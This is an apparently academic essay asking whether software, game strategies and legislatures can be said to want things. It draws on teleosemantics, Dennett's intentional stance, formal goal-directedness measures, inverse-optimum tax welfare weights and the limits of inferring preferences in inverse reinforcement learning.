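The delivery platform also learns from consequences, in a way, but it is less clear that it meets the other conditions. Its schemes do have functions in Millikan's sense, because the software copies schemes that brought in deliveries. A desire for deliveries also requires a representation that directs something to bring deliveries about. The best candidate is the bonus scheme itself, which the payment system reads and carries out. But the scheme only directs the payment system to pay riders, say, an extra two pounds after nine o'clock,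 and once the system has paid, it has fully carried out that direction. If the scheme represents a goal at all, the goal seems to be payments, not deliveries. Dretske would also have doubts, because an engineer connected the delivery count to the choice of scheme, so what the count indicates explains the connection only through her reasons, as with a thermostat. One could build software that learned for itself which of its many records to rely on, and his argument would be much weaker against a platform that used it.

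Teleosemantics has less basis for attributing a purpose to something that has only survived in a population. The traveller who happened to take the right road out of Chicago didn't acquire a purpose by not running out of petrol, because nothing copied her choice of road and nothing about her changed. Random traders have no history of selection. If firms copy successful rivals, as Alchian expected, the copied practice has a function, since it exists in the later firms because it made money in the earlier ones. But a bicycle fleet that has the function of making money doesn't represent money or want it, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood without wanting blood. The managers who decided to copy the practice probably do want money.

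The reply also doesn't cover the fixed strategy in its original form. Press and Dyson found their rules by computer search and algebra, and nothing selected the four numbers for making opponents cooperate. If a player later chooses them for that reason, the purpose is the player's. But the hosts in the evolutionary model have extortionate rules because such rules got more out of the microbes. A host's four numbers would therefore have the function of making microbes cooperate, even if they were identical to a set that had no such function in Press and Dyson's work. Neither set would be a desire on Millikan's view, unless something in the host used its numbers as a representation of the microbes' cooperation.

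It may seem strange that two identical rules could differ in this way. The best-known version of this objection is Davidson's 1987 story of Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact copy of Davidson, which walks home and carries on with his life. The copy has no history of selection or learning, so according to teleosemantics it doesn't want dinner, even if it behaves exactly as though it does. Millikan accepts this result. She is offering a theory of what desires actually are, as a biologist might offer a theory of what hearts are, and she doesn't think intuitions about impossible coincidences count for much against it.

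The delivery platform can provide a more realistic pair. Suppose the software arrives at a bonus scheme after a year of weekly comparisons, and an engineer produces exactly the same scheme by hitting keys at random. Only the first scheme has the function of bringing in deliveries. Yet from then on, identical groups of riders would respond to both schemes in the same way. Anyone who thinks a system's wants should affect what we can expect it to do will doubt that so much can depend on the past.

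## Attributing wants because they predict behaviour

Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that something has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent that has them. By this test, if two bonus schemes are identical, either both want something or neither does, however they came about. He admits that his earlier arguments for this view had persuaded few people.

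### Three stances

Dennett describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance finds out what the thing is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook does roughly this when she predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physical details and assumes the thing will behave as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, knowing its design no longer helps, and we have to go back to physics.

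To take the intentional stance, we treat a system as a rational agent and work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose. We then predict that it will do whatever would further those desires if those beliefs were true. For example, we predict that a chess computer won't take a knight if doing so would lose it a rook. Often we can't predict the exact move, but we can rule out most of the legal ones.

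From the physical stance, predicting the delivery platform's bonuses for next week from the currents in its servers would be hopeless. From the design stance, the software compares two totals and keeps the scheme with the higher one, so anyone who knows the totals can predict which scheme will stay. From the intentional stance, the software wants deliveries and believes, because of the count, that one scheme brings in more of them, so it will keep that scheme. In an ordinary week, the design and intentional stances give the same prediction.

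### What "it wants deliveries" adds

The predictions differ once circumstances change. A person who wants something and has beliefs about how to get it will look for new means when the old ones stop working. Suppose a rival company starts giving its riders free meals and half of the platform's riders leave. If the software wanted deliveries, we would expect it to try meals too, or to advertise for riders. If we describe it only as keeping the higher number, we would expect it just to go on comparing slightly altered bonus tables.

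We also expect something that wanted deliveries to seek information. When two schemes produced almost the same result, it might run the trial for another week or check whether rain had affected one half of the riders more than the other. It might give up the weekly comparison if the constant changes in pay were driving riders away. The invented software does none of this. Whenever the two descriptions disagree, the one about the higher number correctly predicts what the software does.

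A rider who has never seen the app's code may still find the intentional stance useful. If she thinks of the app as wanting deliveries, she will guess that a bonus for staying logged in at four in the morning won't last long. But she could make the same guess by assuming only that the app keeps whatever brings in more deliveries.

Taking this stance toward the fixed strategy can do harm. The four probabilities already give the best possible prediction of the rule's moves, and an opponent who thinks the rule wants him to cooperate may hold out for better terms, which it will never offer. The legislature is a better candidate. If tax lawyers discover a loophole, assuming that the legislature wants revenue lets us predict that it will close the loophole or raise the money in some other way, which nobody could predict from the printed schedule.

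Dennett uses a thermostat to explain what a richer case would need. He is willing, half jokingly, to grant it a few beliefs, such as the belief that the room is too cold. But the same mechanism could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so we have little reason to say that its states are about heat. He then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, and enough knowledge of geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses its own fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do, until the only sensible interpretation is that it has beliefs about the temperature of this room. The platform's software is much closer to the original thermostat. If someone fed it clicks on a newspaper's website, it would choose headlines just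 as it now chooses bonuses.

### The objection that such wants are too cheap

If predictability is enough for wanting, many things may want something. Abel and colleagues point out that a rock can be said to have the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. In their example of a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees, an observer who says that its goal is 20 degrees will always predict its behaviour correctly.

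Dennett raises the same objection against himself, using the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose the lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. If it is rational, it will stay put, and it does. Dennett answers that these beliefs and desires give us no predictive power we didn't already have, because we knew the lectern would stay put and made them up to fit. The same answer applies to the broken thermostat, since "it is stuck" predicts everything that the supposed goal does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) adds that a falling stone's supposed desire to reach the ground would not explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newtonian physics predicts the whole path directly.

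How much attributing wants to a system helps us predict its behaviour depends on how much we already know about it. An engineer doesn't need to think of a thermostat as wanting anything, though other people may find it convenient. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians so clever that they could predict human behaviour from physics alone. They wouldn't need to think of us as having beliefs, but it would be odd to conclude that we had none.

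Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. Suppose they predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. Countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. The Martians would not see that all these movements are ways of ordering 500 shares. "The decision to adopt the intentional stance is free", Dennett writes, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact.

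This reply is a good defence of attributing wants to people, but a weaker defence of attributing them to the platform. If the platform's software were rewritten in another language or run on different machines, Martians who studied only the circuits would miss what all the versions had in common, which is that they keep the scheme with the higher total. But we can describe that pattern from the design stance, without attributing any wants to the platform.

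Dennett draws no sharp boundary between real wants and convenient ways of talking. The stance works a little even for clams, for apple trees that blossom too early because they "conclude" that spring has come, and for lightning, which an electrician told him always wants to find the best way to ground. He thinks separating the true believers from the rest would be an endless task. This could be a defect in his theory, or it could be that wanting comes in degrees, in which case the platform may want deliveries to a degree too small to matter.

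### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains what makes a pattern real. He prints six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety black or white dots. The program that made them printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along each row, which gives five black bars. It then added random errors, very few in one picture and so many in another that the bars disappear.

Sending someone a picture by listing all the dots takes 900 bits. If there are few errors, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. In the noisiest picture, the list of exceptions is so long that describing the bars saves nothing, so by this criterion the bars are not a real pattern there, even though the same program produced them.

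Two people can find different real patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones bets on a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown bets on a complicated one that gives fewer errors but takes much longer to calculate. If both get rich, Dennett sees no need to say that one of them is wrong.

His example closest to the delivery platform is a chess player in the Game of Life. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are on or off, in which each cell's next state depends only on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbours are on. People have proved that such cells can form a general-purpose computer, which could run a chess program. One could predict the program's moves by calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, but working out White's best move is vastly easier and only a little riskier. The platform offers no comparable shortcut,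 because its rule is one line long and "it wants deliveries" is hardly shorter.

Fodor, who argued that a mindless process can't select for one of two linked traits, also rejects this account of belief. According to Dennett, Fodor thinks beliefs are real only if the pattern we notice in behaviour matches a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett thinks the order in behaviour could be the combined effect of many small processes, none of which has that order itself. If Fodor is right, predicting a system's behaviour well by attributing wants to it is at most evidence that it has them, and we would still have to look inside the system to check.

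### Comparing an agent with a device

Even if prediction is the right test, the intentional stance doesn't give exact predictions until someone specifies what a rational agent would do. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, notes that Dennett deliberately left rationality undefined. Orseau and colleagues address this by formally comparing two descriptions of the same system, one as a device that responds to its inputs and one as an agent that acts to achieve some goal. They leave out the design stance, so "device" covers any description in terms of inputs and outputs.

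Each model assigns a probability to the behaviour that was actually observed. If we start out thinking that "agent" and "device" are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability that the agent model gave to the behaviour and D is the probability that the device model gave to it.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device model, each move depends only on what is in front of the triangle and on its previous move. In the agent model, the triangle heads for one of the balloons, usually taking a best step towards it but sometimes making a mistake. The table scores each model by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the whole path, so lower scores are better.

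| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then another, if the agent must keep one goal | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
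| The same path, if the agent may change goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The clumsy path to the blue balloon favours an agent even more strongly, because that balloon is hard to reach and a simple device would be unlikely to get there. So the method doesn't require a system to be good at pursuing its goal.

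The method compares two kinds of description, so it can't show that both are poor. It rates the random path as 92 per cent likely to be a device, but only because the device model did less badly than the other one. A model that gave each of the four directions an equal chance would score 138.63, which is better than either.

A system can be purely reactive and still count as an agent. Orseau and colleagues mention the part of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that picks moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. For a thermostat, the two kinds of description are about equally simple. The platform resembles the thermostat. The agent hypothesis might be that it aims to have the scheme with the higher count in force, and the device hypothesis that it keeps whichever scheme has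 the higher count. Both give the same probability to every choice, so even a hundred years of records would not change the odds between them.

### Scoring choices against a stated goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better than chance we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given goal. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a system that makes one or more decisions, it is

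G = max E[ Σ ( ln p(choice | situation) − ln(1/n) ) ].

Here n is the number of options at each decision, and p is the probability that a model of something pursuing the goal assigns to the option the system chose. The sum runs over the decisions, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. The formula takes a maximum because a system can pursue a goal with more or less skill. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the model that achieves it but otherwise behaves as randomly as possible, to avoid unnecessary assumptions. They then use whichever of these models predicts the system best.

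Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Let the cheese be worth +1 and its absence −1. For a single choice like this, the model gives each option a probability proportional to e^(β × value), where β stands for skill. At β = 0 the model chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the cheese ever more reliably. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese four times in five. The best model then has β = ln 2, because e^(ln 2) is 2 and e^(−ln 2) is 1/2, which makes the cheese four times as likely as the other side. The scores, in units called nats, are as follows:

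- Always towards the cheese: ln 1 − ln 0.5 = 0.69
- Four times in five: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19
- At random: ln 0.5 − ln 0.5 = 0

A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, since its choices are just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, because the best model then has half the β and makes the same predictions. Easy goals produce low scores. When the researchers enlarged the target area in steps in a small simulated world, a perfect performer's score fell each time, because more ways of behaving would have reached the target.

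The goal-directedness score is always zero for anything the system can't affect. Strawson's Weather Watchers, who want sunshine but can't do anything, would therefore score zero for sunshine. This is a reason not to treat the score as a measure of wanting, though it isn't a flaw in a measure of goal-directedness. We can also attribute a goal to a system without attributing a desire. Datteri describes a method from psychology, John Anderson's rational analysis, which predicts behaviour by assuming that a system is well adapted to some goal in its environment. Using this method, we can say that a thermostat has the goal of keeping the temperature within a certain range without implying that it desires this.

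The platform's score depends on the goal we state. If the goal is to have the scheme with last week's higher count in force, the software chooses correctly every time and gets the maximum of 0.69 nats a week. But that goal is little more than a description of what the software does, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that anything that always acts the same way in the same situation gets a perfect score when the goal is to take the actions it already takes. A more interesting goal is more deliveries in future. Suppose again that the scheme with the higher count is the better one three times in four, and that the better scheme is always better by the same amount. The score is then 0.13 nats a week, equal to the 0.19 bits calculated earlier. If the better scheme also always keeps riders out longer, by a constant amount, the goal of longer hours scores 0.13 too.

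MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices are connected to an outcome only through an intermediate step, the system will look at least as goal-directed towards the step as towards the outcome. This makes the second score less surprising. If bonuses affected deliveries only by keeping riders out late, the software would look at least as goal-directed towards keeping riders out late as towards deliveries, even though, by Bentham's test, it doesn't intend to keep them out late.

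### Prior choices in every measure

A score of 0 can also be hard to interpret. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, put the mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every path is then equally good for obtaining cheese, so a mouse searching desperately and one wandering about both score 0. That seems right for the wanderer, but 0 is the highest score any behaviour could get in that grid, so it can't show that a mouse doesn't want cheese. MacDermott and colleagues could accept this, since they say that the score measures how much evidence a set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence needn't mean a lack of goals. On the platform, a week-long strike by restaurants would have the same effect as removing the cheese.

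Rajcic and Søgaard's other difficulty is harder to set aside. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, or would any piece do? Does it want cheese now, or would it settle for having some later? Perhaps it only wants to stop being hungry. One can always add another condition to a goal, and someone has to decide which versions to test. The same is true of "deliveries". The software may favour completed orders, paid orders, or orders from this city's restaurants, and in most weeks these go up and down together. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score reveals only how well a system fits the model that someone has chosen for it. (A second mouse that reacts to the first makes even the choice of model difficult.)

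Looking inside the system may not avoid the problem. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance. The researchers concede that the programs could be at fault, but suspect that so many different sets of weights can serve the same goal that they share no recognisable pattern. The platform's single line of code is easier to read, but if the database contains no unpaid orders, reading the code doesn't settle whether the goal is any order or only a paid one.

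Abel and colleagues generalise the point. They set four conditions for agency, and each choice in their reference frame corresponds to one of them.

Their first claim is about individuality: an agent needs a boundary. A person using a stick may form one system with it or be a separate system, depending on what she is doing. Likewise, the platform may be the comparison program alone or the whole company.

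An agent must also be the source of its actions. A bird flapping its wings is acting, while a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not. Abel and colleagues argue that whether something counts as the source depends on which variables we put into our causal model, and that two reasonable models can give different answers. If the model contains only delivery counts and bonus schemes, the software looks like the source of the late bonus. If we add customers' appetites and riders' willingness to work, it may look as though dinner-time demand raised the bonus and the software only transmitted the effect.

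The third condition is that an agent has goals. But every behaviour fits some goal, including the empty goal for which all outcomes are equally good. We therefore need a further principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, such as preferring simple goals or those that help us predict behaviour.

Finally, an agent adapts its behaviour to what happens. Abel and colleagues quote a 1963 article by the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who held that every system is adaptive with respect to something, and that what matters is what it is adaptive to. If a change of move counts as adapting, the fixed strategy adapts in every round, because its moves change with the opponent's. It seemed to be the one case that doesn't adapt because its four probabilities never change. The tax schedule likewise takes more from someone whose income rises, although its figures stay the same.

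Calling the platform "purely adaptive" is no more neutral than saying "it wants deliveries". Zadeh's point matters because people often treat the first as plain description and the second as adding speculation. To call the platform adaptive, one has to decide what counts as a change and what the changes respond to. Anyone who says that it adapts so as to increase deliveries has already picked deliveries, rather than hours or the number of bags, as the outcome that matters. Those who say it wants deliveries make the same choice. "Adaptive" is still the weaker claim, because it leaves open whether the platform has an aim.

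### Does anything go?

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary. Even if they are right, the comparison with frames of reference in physics suggests that whether the platform wants deliveries is not a matter of taste. A suitcase on a train's luggage rack is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track. Both descriptions are correct, but once we have said what we are measuring against, the speed isn't up to us. The grid experiment works the same way. The verdict on one of the paths reverses depending on whether the agent model may change goals, but no one chose the scores of 92.14 and 30.30.

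Some frames are better than others. Someone can describe the lectern as a lover of the centre of the civilised world, but the description won't help them predict what it will do. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we might choose frames by their predictive or explanatory power. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) proposes a similar test for free will, which is whether we have good explanatory reasons to see a system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives and control what it does.

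Such a principle won't always produce a single answer. The rider and the engineer know different things and have different amounts of time, so the most useful description may be different for each. Two descriptions may also predict equally well. Dennett accepts that there may then be no fact about which beliefs and desires a person has, but he adds that whether a given case is like this is an objective matter.

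The purpose of the question also rules out some frames. Suppose we want to know whether the platform would pursue deliveries by other means if bonuses stopped working. A model in which the platform can only choose which of two bonus schemes to keep can't help, because that model includes no other means. MacDermott and colleagues make the related suggestion that a system's true goals should keep predicting its behaviour when circumstances change, whereas a spurious goal may fit only the circumstances in which we observed it.

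By this standard, whether the system wants deliveries depends largely on what we count as the system. If it is only the comparison program, "it keeps the higher number" predicts its behaviour as well as "it wants deliveries" in ordinary weeks and better in unusual ones. If it is the whole company, including managers who would repair the two-bag fault or start offering free meals, "it wants deliveries" predicts much that nobody could learn from the code. The two conclusions are consistent because they are about different systems.

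## Inferring the aims of a tax system from its rates

A legislature that wants revenue must decide whom to tax, and its decisions may show whom it cares about. *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017) takes as its motto Joe Biden's 2008 campaign remark: "Show me your budget, and I will tell you what you value." Economists have turned this idea into a calculation called the inverse-optimum method. It works backwards from a tax schedule to welfare weights, which are the values the schedule implies for money going to people at each income.

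### From rates to weights

An economist who uses the method assumes that the schedule is the best one available for some objective, usually a weighted sum of everyone's wellbeing. She finds out how many people earn each income and how much of an extra pound each of them would lose in tax. She also needs an estimate of how people's earnings would change if the rates changed. Then she can solve for the weights. If the schedule is the best one, no small change can improve it, so the value of giving a group a little more money must equal what it would cost the government. She can therefore work out the value by estimating the cost.

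For the highest incomes, the calculation comes down to one line:

weight = 1 − [t/(1 − t)] × e × a

Here t is the marginal tax rate, the share of each extra pound that goes in tax. The responsiveness of income, e, is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep of each extra pound rises by 1 per cent. The thinness of the income tail, a, is the average income of people above a high threshold, divided by the amount by which that average exceeds the threshold. If people who earn over £100,000 earn £150,000 on average, a is 150/50, or 3. If fewer of them had very high incomes, the average would be closer to the threshold and a would be larger.

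Suppose that t is 0.75 and a is 3, and that the government considers raising the rate on income over £100,000 to 76 per cent. A top earner on £150,000 would pay £500 more if her earnings stayed the same. But she would keep 24p of each extra pound instead of 25p, which is 4 per cent less. If e is 0.2, her income would fall by 0.8 per cent, or £1,200, and the government would lose about £900 in tax on it, leaving it about £400 worse off overall. (The calculation ignores the pay she gives up, because she was almost indifferent between those last few pounds and the work it took to earn them.) For 75 per cent to be the best rate, taking £500 from her must be worth exactly the £400 of public money that it loses, so each pound of hers must be worth −0.8 pounds of public money.

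If e is 0.1, she reduces her income by only £600. The government loses £450 of tax on that £600 and comes out £50 ahead. Her £500 then counts for £50, so the weight is +0.1. The table gives the result for two more values of e, along with the top rate that would raise the most revenue, 1/(1 + ae).

| Responsiveness e | Change in revenue per top earner if the rate rises to 76% | Weight on top earners at 75% | Rate that raises the most revenue |
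|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +£275 | +0.55 | 87% |
| 0.1 | +£50 | +0.1 | 77% |
| 0.2 | −£400 | −0.8 | 62.5% |
| 0.3 | −£850 | −1.7 | 53% |

If the legislature believes that e is 0.1, its 75 per cent rate suggests that it cares a little about top earners. If it believes that e is 0.2, the same rate suggests that it will give up tax revenue to make them poorer. On Smith's theory of desire, wanting something means being disposed to do what one believes will bring it about, so nobody can infer a want from behaviour without also attributing a belief.

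### Weights in four countries

Bastani and Lundberg applied the method to Sweden from 1971 to 2012, using tax records from a random sample of about 300,000 people. They limited the analysis to single people without children, aged 25 to 59. Their tax rates include payroll taxes and VAT, which brought the top marginal rate to a peak of 91 per cent in 1982. With e at 0.2, the weight on top earners was negative in every year, ranging from −6 to −0.2, and from the early 1990s it settled just above −1. With a lower e, it was positive in the later years. The weight would be zero with e between 0.03 and 0.16, depending on the year.

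Sweden is a good place to look for the legislature's beliefs because its governments commission public reports on tax policy. The committee that prepared the large tax reform of 1990–91 put the response of labour supply at 0.25 to 0.3. In 2009 the finance ministry assumed 0.05 or 0.1 for men and 0.1 or 0.15 for women, though these figures are for hours worked, a narrower measure than income. Official beliefs have therefore covered most of the range over which the weight changes sign. Stated beliefs may also be insincere. Bastani and Lundberg have to rule out that right-of-centre politicians exaggerate how strongly people respond to taxes when they want a tax cut because they care more about the people who would benefit.

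The weights on other incomes are also odd. In most years the Swedish weights on workers rose with income up to about the 40th or 50th percentile and then fell, while people without work had a high weight, between 1.6 and 3.3. One would expect a government that dislikes inequality to give the most weight to the poorest workers and less as incomes rise. Bastani and Lundberg leave open whether politicians favoured the middle class or were trying to win over the typical voter.

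The Dutch study comes closer to isolating what particular politicians want. All the major parties submit detailed proposals to CPB, the Dutch bureau for economic policy analysis, which has calculated the effects of the parties' programmes before every national election since 1986. Jacobs and colleagues inferred weights from the 2002 proposals of four parties, from the socialists to the conservative-liberals. They used the same estimates of people's responses as CPB, so they did not have to guess what each party believed about those responses.

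The parties of the left gave more weight to the poor and less to the rich than the parties of the right, but all four gave the most weight to middle incomes. The weight on top earners was slightly negative under the existing system, though it became positive if people responded half as strongly. The parties were also much closer to each other than their speeches suggested. By a measure based on how much the weights vary, the socialists' proposals differed from the existing system by 14 per cent, and the other three parties' by 5 per cent or less.

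Some of these weights are unlikely to reflect what anyone wanted. The socialists proposed to withdraw a child subsidy completely at an income of €90,000, which makes the inferred weight jump and then drop around that figure. Taken literally, this would mean they cared much more about families just below €90,000 than about families just above it. It is far more likely that they wanted to stop subsidising well-off parents and had to choose a cutoff.

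The distribution of incomes in the Netherlands also explains more of the pattern in the weights than the tax rates do. A party's weights could therefore change because people's earnings changed, even if the party kept the same tax policy for twenty years. Jacobs and colleagues call their results political weights, to avoid implying that the parties were simply maximising social welfare. A party might propose a tax to win votes, or because it will need coalition partners.

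In *Normative Judgments Implicit in the Tax System*, Isaak and Jessen (2024) simulated small tax cuts in Germany for particular incomes and household types, and calculated what each would cost once people had adjusted their work. They found that the system is optimal if society values an extra euro for the poorest tenth of households about three times as much as one for households in the middle. These values, called weights, were almost flat from the middle to the top. At low to medium incomes, couples had much higher weights than single people with a comparable standard of living.

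The result for couples depends on how the economist models decisions about work. A tax cut for couples on modest incomes gives some better-off couples a reason to earn less, often by having one partner work less, so it costs more than a similar cut for single people. Older models missed many of these responses because they allowed people to move only into the next income group or out of work. *Measuring Redistributive Preferences Implicit in Tax Policy* (Isaak and Jessen, 2026), an updated version of the study, reports the same main findings and stresses that such restrictions materially change the inferred preferences. Economists who agreed about the tax schedule but modeled family life differently would therefore attribute different wants to the German state.

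U.S. tax rates seem to give the rich more weight than economists would expect. Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016), in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, studied the period from 1979 to 2010, which included a 1986 reform that cut the top rate on earnings from 50 to 28 per cent. With e at 0.3, the weight on the top 1 per cent was above 0.6 in 1990, 2000 and 2010, compared with an average of 1 for the whole population. Economists usually assume that it should be close to zero, because an extra dollar makes so little difference to someone rich. Even with e at 0.6, which is higher than most estimates, the weight was above 0.4 in 2010.

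Lockwood and Weinzierl conclude that at least one of three common assumptions must be false: that tax policy broadly reflects what the public values, that the public's beliefs about e are close to economists' estimates, and that the public gives little weight to the richest. In surveys, a large majority of Americans say high earners should pay more, which suggests that policy doesn't reflect what they value. But Lockwood and Weinzierl found in their own survey that such answers may depend on what information people have just received, so they don't claim to have settled the matter.

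### What a negative weight could mean

When the weight on top earners is negative, the government could cut their taxes, collect more money, and spend it on everyone else without making anyone worse off. It is therefore strange for a legislature to keep such a rate, and there are several possible explanations.

The legislature might really want top earners to have less. Bastani and Lundberg suggest that Swedish politicians may have valued a narrow spread of incomes enough to give up some revenue for it. Legislators could have reasons other than spite. Jacobs and colleagues mention arguments that very high pay draws people into wasteful competition for status, or that concentrated wealth damages democracy, though they doubt that the wealth argument fits the Netherlands. A legislator who accepts one of these arguments wants lower top incomes as a means to something else, and the negative weight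 shows only how much revenue she would give up to get them.

The rate could also be a mistake. If legislators thought that e was 0.1 when it was really 0.2, they would set a rate of 75 per cent, mistakenly believing that it brought in money. Some of the Swedish history fits this explanation. During the 1980s people grew more concerned that high rates discouraged work, and a series of reforms brought the top rate down towards the level that raises the most revenue. Bastani and Lundberg think that politicians may have come to understand the trade-offs better. That seems more plausible than that they suddenly stopped wanting to make the rich poorer, but governments and voters also changed over those years, and their aims may have changed too.

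The rate may also persist without anyone having chosen it as the best one. A tax cut for the rich is unpopular immediately, while the extra revenue may take several years to arrive, so a legislator who expects an election next spring has a reason to leave the rate alone. If enough of her colleagues reason the same way, the rate can survive even though they all know it loses money. Their aim is to be re-elected, and none of them wants top earners to be poorer.

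The delivery platform's software ignores costs, and an economist using this method could easily mistake that oversight for a value. Suppose that by December the late bonus costs the company £9 for every additional delivery, and the company earns £3 from each one. If she assumed that the bonus was optimal, she would conclude that the company valued a delivery at £9, and she might speculate that it was trying to drive a rival out of business.

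### Weights as costs

*Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* (Hendren, 2020) treats the same numbers as what it costs the government to give one more dollar to people at each income, an interpretation that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. If nobody changed their behaviour, the cost would be one dollar at every income. In practice, a tax cut for high earners leads them to earn more, and they pay tax on the additional income, so the government recovers part of the money. A larger tax credit for low earners costs extra, because some people adjust their earnings to get more of it.

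Hendren estimates from 2012 American tax returns that giving a dollar to people with the lowest incomes costs about $1.15, and giving one to people at the top costs about $0.65. The government could therefore take a dollar from the poor and give the rich about $1.77 (1.15/0.65). These figures help in judging other policies. Suppose a new bus route is worth a dollar to poor people for every $1.50 it costs the rich. The route delivers that dollar for less than the tax system would, since a transfer through taxes would cost the rich about $1.77, even though the route costs more in total dollars than it is worth.

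None of this depends on the tax schedule being good or on anyone having chosen it. In *Efficient Welfare Weights* (2019), an earlier draft, Hendren argues that there is a case for using the weights even if one disagrees with the schedule's shape. On this reading, the −0.8 in the worked example means that giving top earners another pound would leave the government 80p better off. Likewise, the German result for couples means only that couples are more expensive to help.

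The cost of helping someone equals the value that a legislature places on helping them only if the legislature has weighed one against the other and stopped at the right point. Calculating the cost also requires knowing how strongly people really respond (e), whereas inferring what the legislature wants requires knowing how strongly it thinks they respond. If e is really 0.2 but the legislature believes it is 0.1, the cost is −0.8 and the inferred want is +0.1. Using the true figure to infer a preference would then make the legislature seem hostile towards people whom it slightly favours.

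### Goals and mistakes

Inverse-optimum studies assume that the legislature pursues its objective without error, given its beliefs. Without that assumption, the same rates are consistent with many more possible aims. Computer scientists encountered this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what people want from what they do. They represent a person's wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to every possible action in every situation.

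Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted in 2000 that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every choice is then equally good. Likewise, if a legislature cared about neither revenue nor anybody's wellbeing, every tax schedule would be equally good. The inverse-optimum method rules out this answer only by assuming that public money has value.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which represents everything that turns those wants into actions, including her biases and errors. Even if an observer knew exactly what she would do in every situation, any reward function would fit her behaviour when combined with a suitable planner.

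Applied to a tax schedule, three of their combinations look like this:

- The legislature wants nothing, and it has a planner that would produce this schedule whatever it wanted.
- The legislature wants exactly this schedule, for no further reason, and always does what it wants.
- The legislature wants above all to avoid this schedule, and always does the opposite of what it wants.

These descriptions sound silly, but a preference for simplicity doesn't rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any combination that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. The three silly combinations are barely longer than that, because each adds only a few instructions. A realistic account of what someone wants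 and how she goes wrong has to say more, so it is likely to be longer.

Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. We can take a realistic account and reverse both the rewards and the planner, so that it pursues whatever scores worst. The two changes cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program grows by only a few symbols. For example, the delivery platform's choices fit equally well with a system that wants more deliveries and chooses well or one that wants fewer and chooses as badly as it can. Similarly, the fixed strategy could be a perfect attempt to gain three times as much as the opponent or a hopeless attempt to gain the same amount.

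A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore claim their result only for reasonable languages, and they admit that "reasonable" has no settled definition. This leaves a gap in the proof, but it probably doesn't help much, because a language designed to make sensible goals short to describe would already contain our opinions about which goals are sensible.

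They conclude that we need what they call normative assumptions about a person's goals or reasoning, which observation alone can't supply. People share many of these. When a chess player loses her queen and groans, everyone assumes she blundered, although the move and the groan would also fit a player who wanted to lose her queen and groans when she is pleased. Dennett's intentional stance includes such an assumption, because taking it means treating the system as rational. The choice of a planner is thus another of the prior choices that Abel and colleagues call a reference frame.

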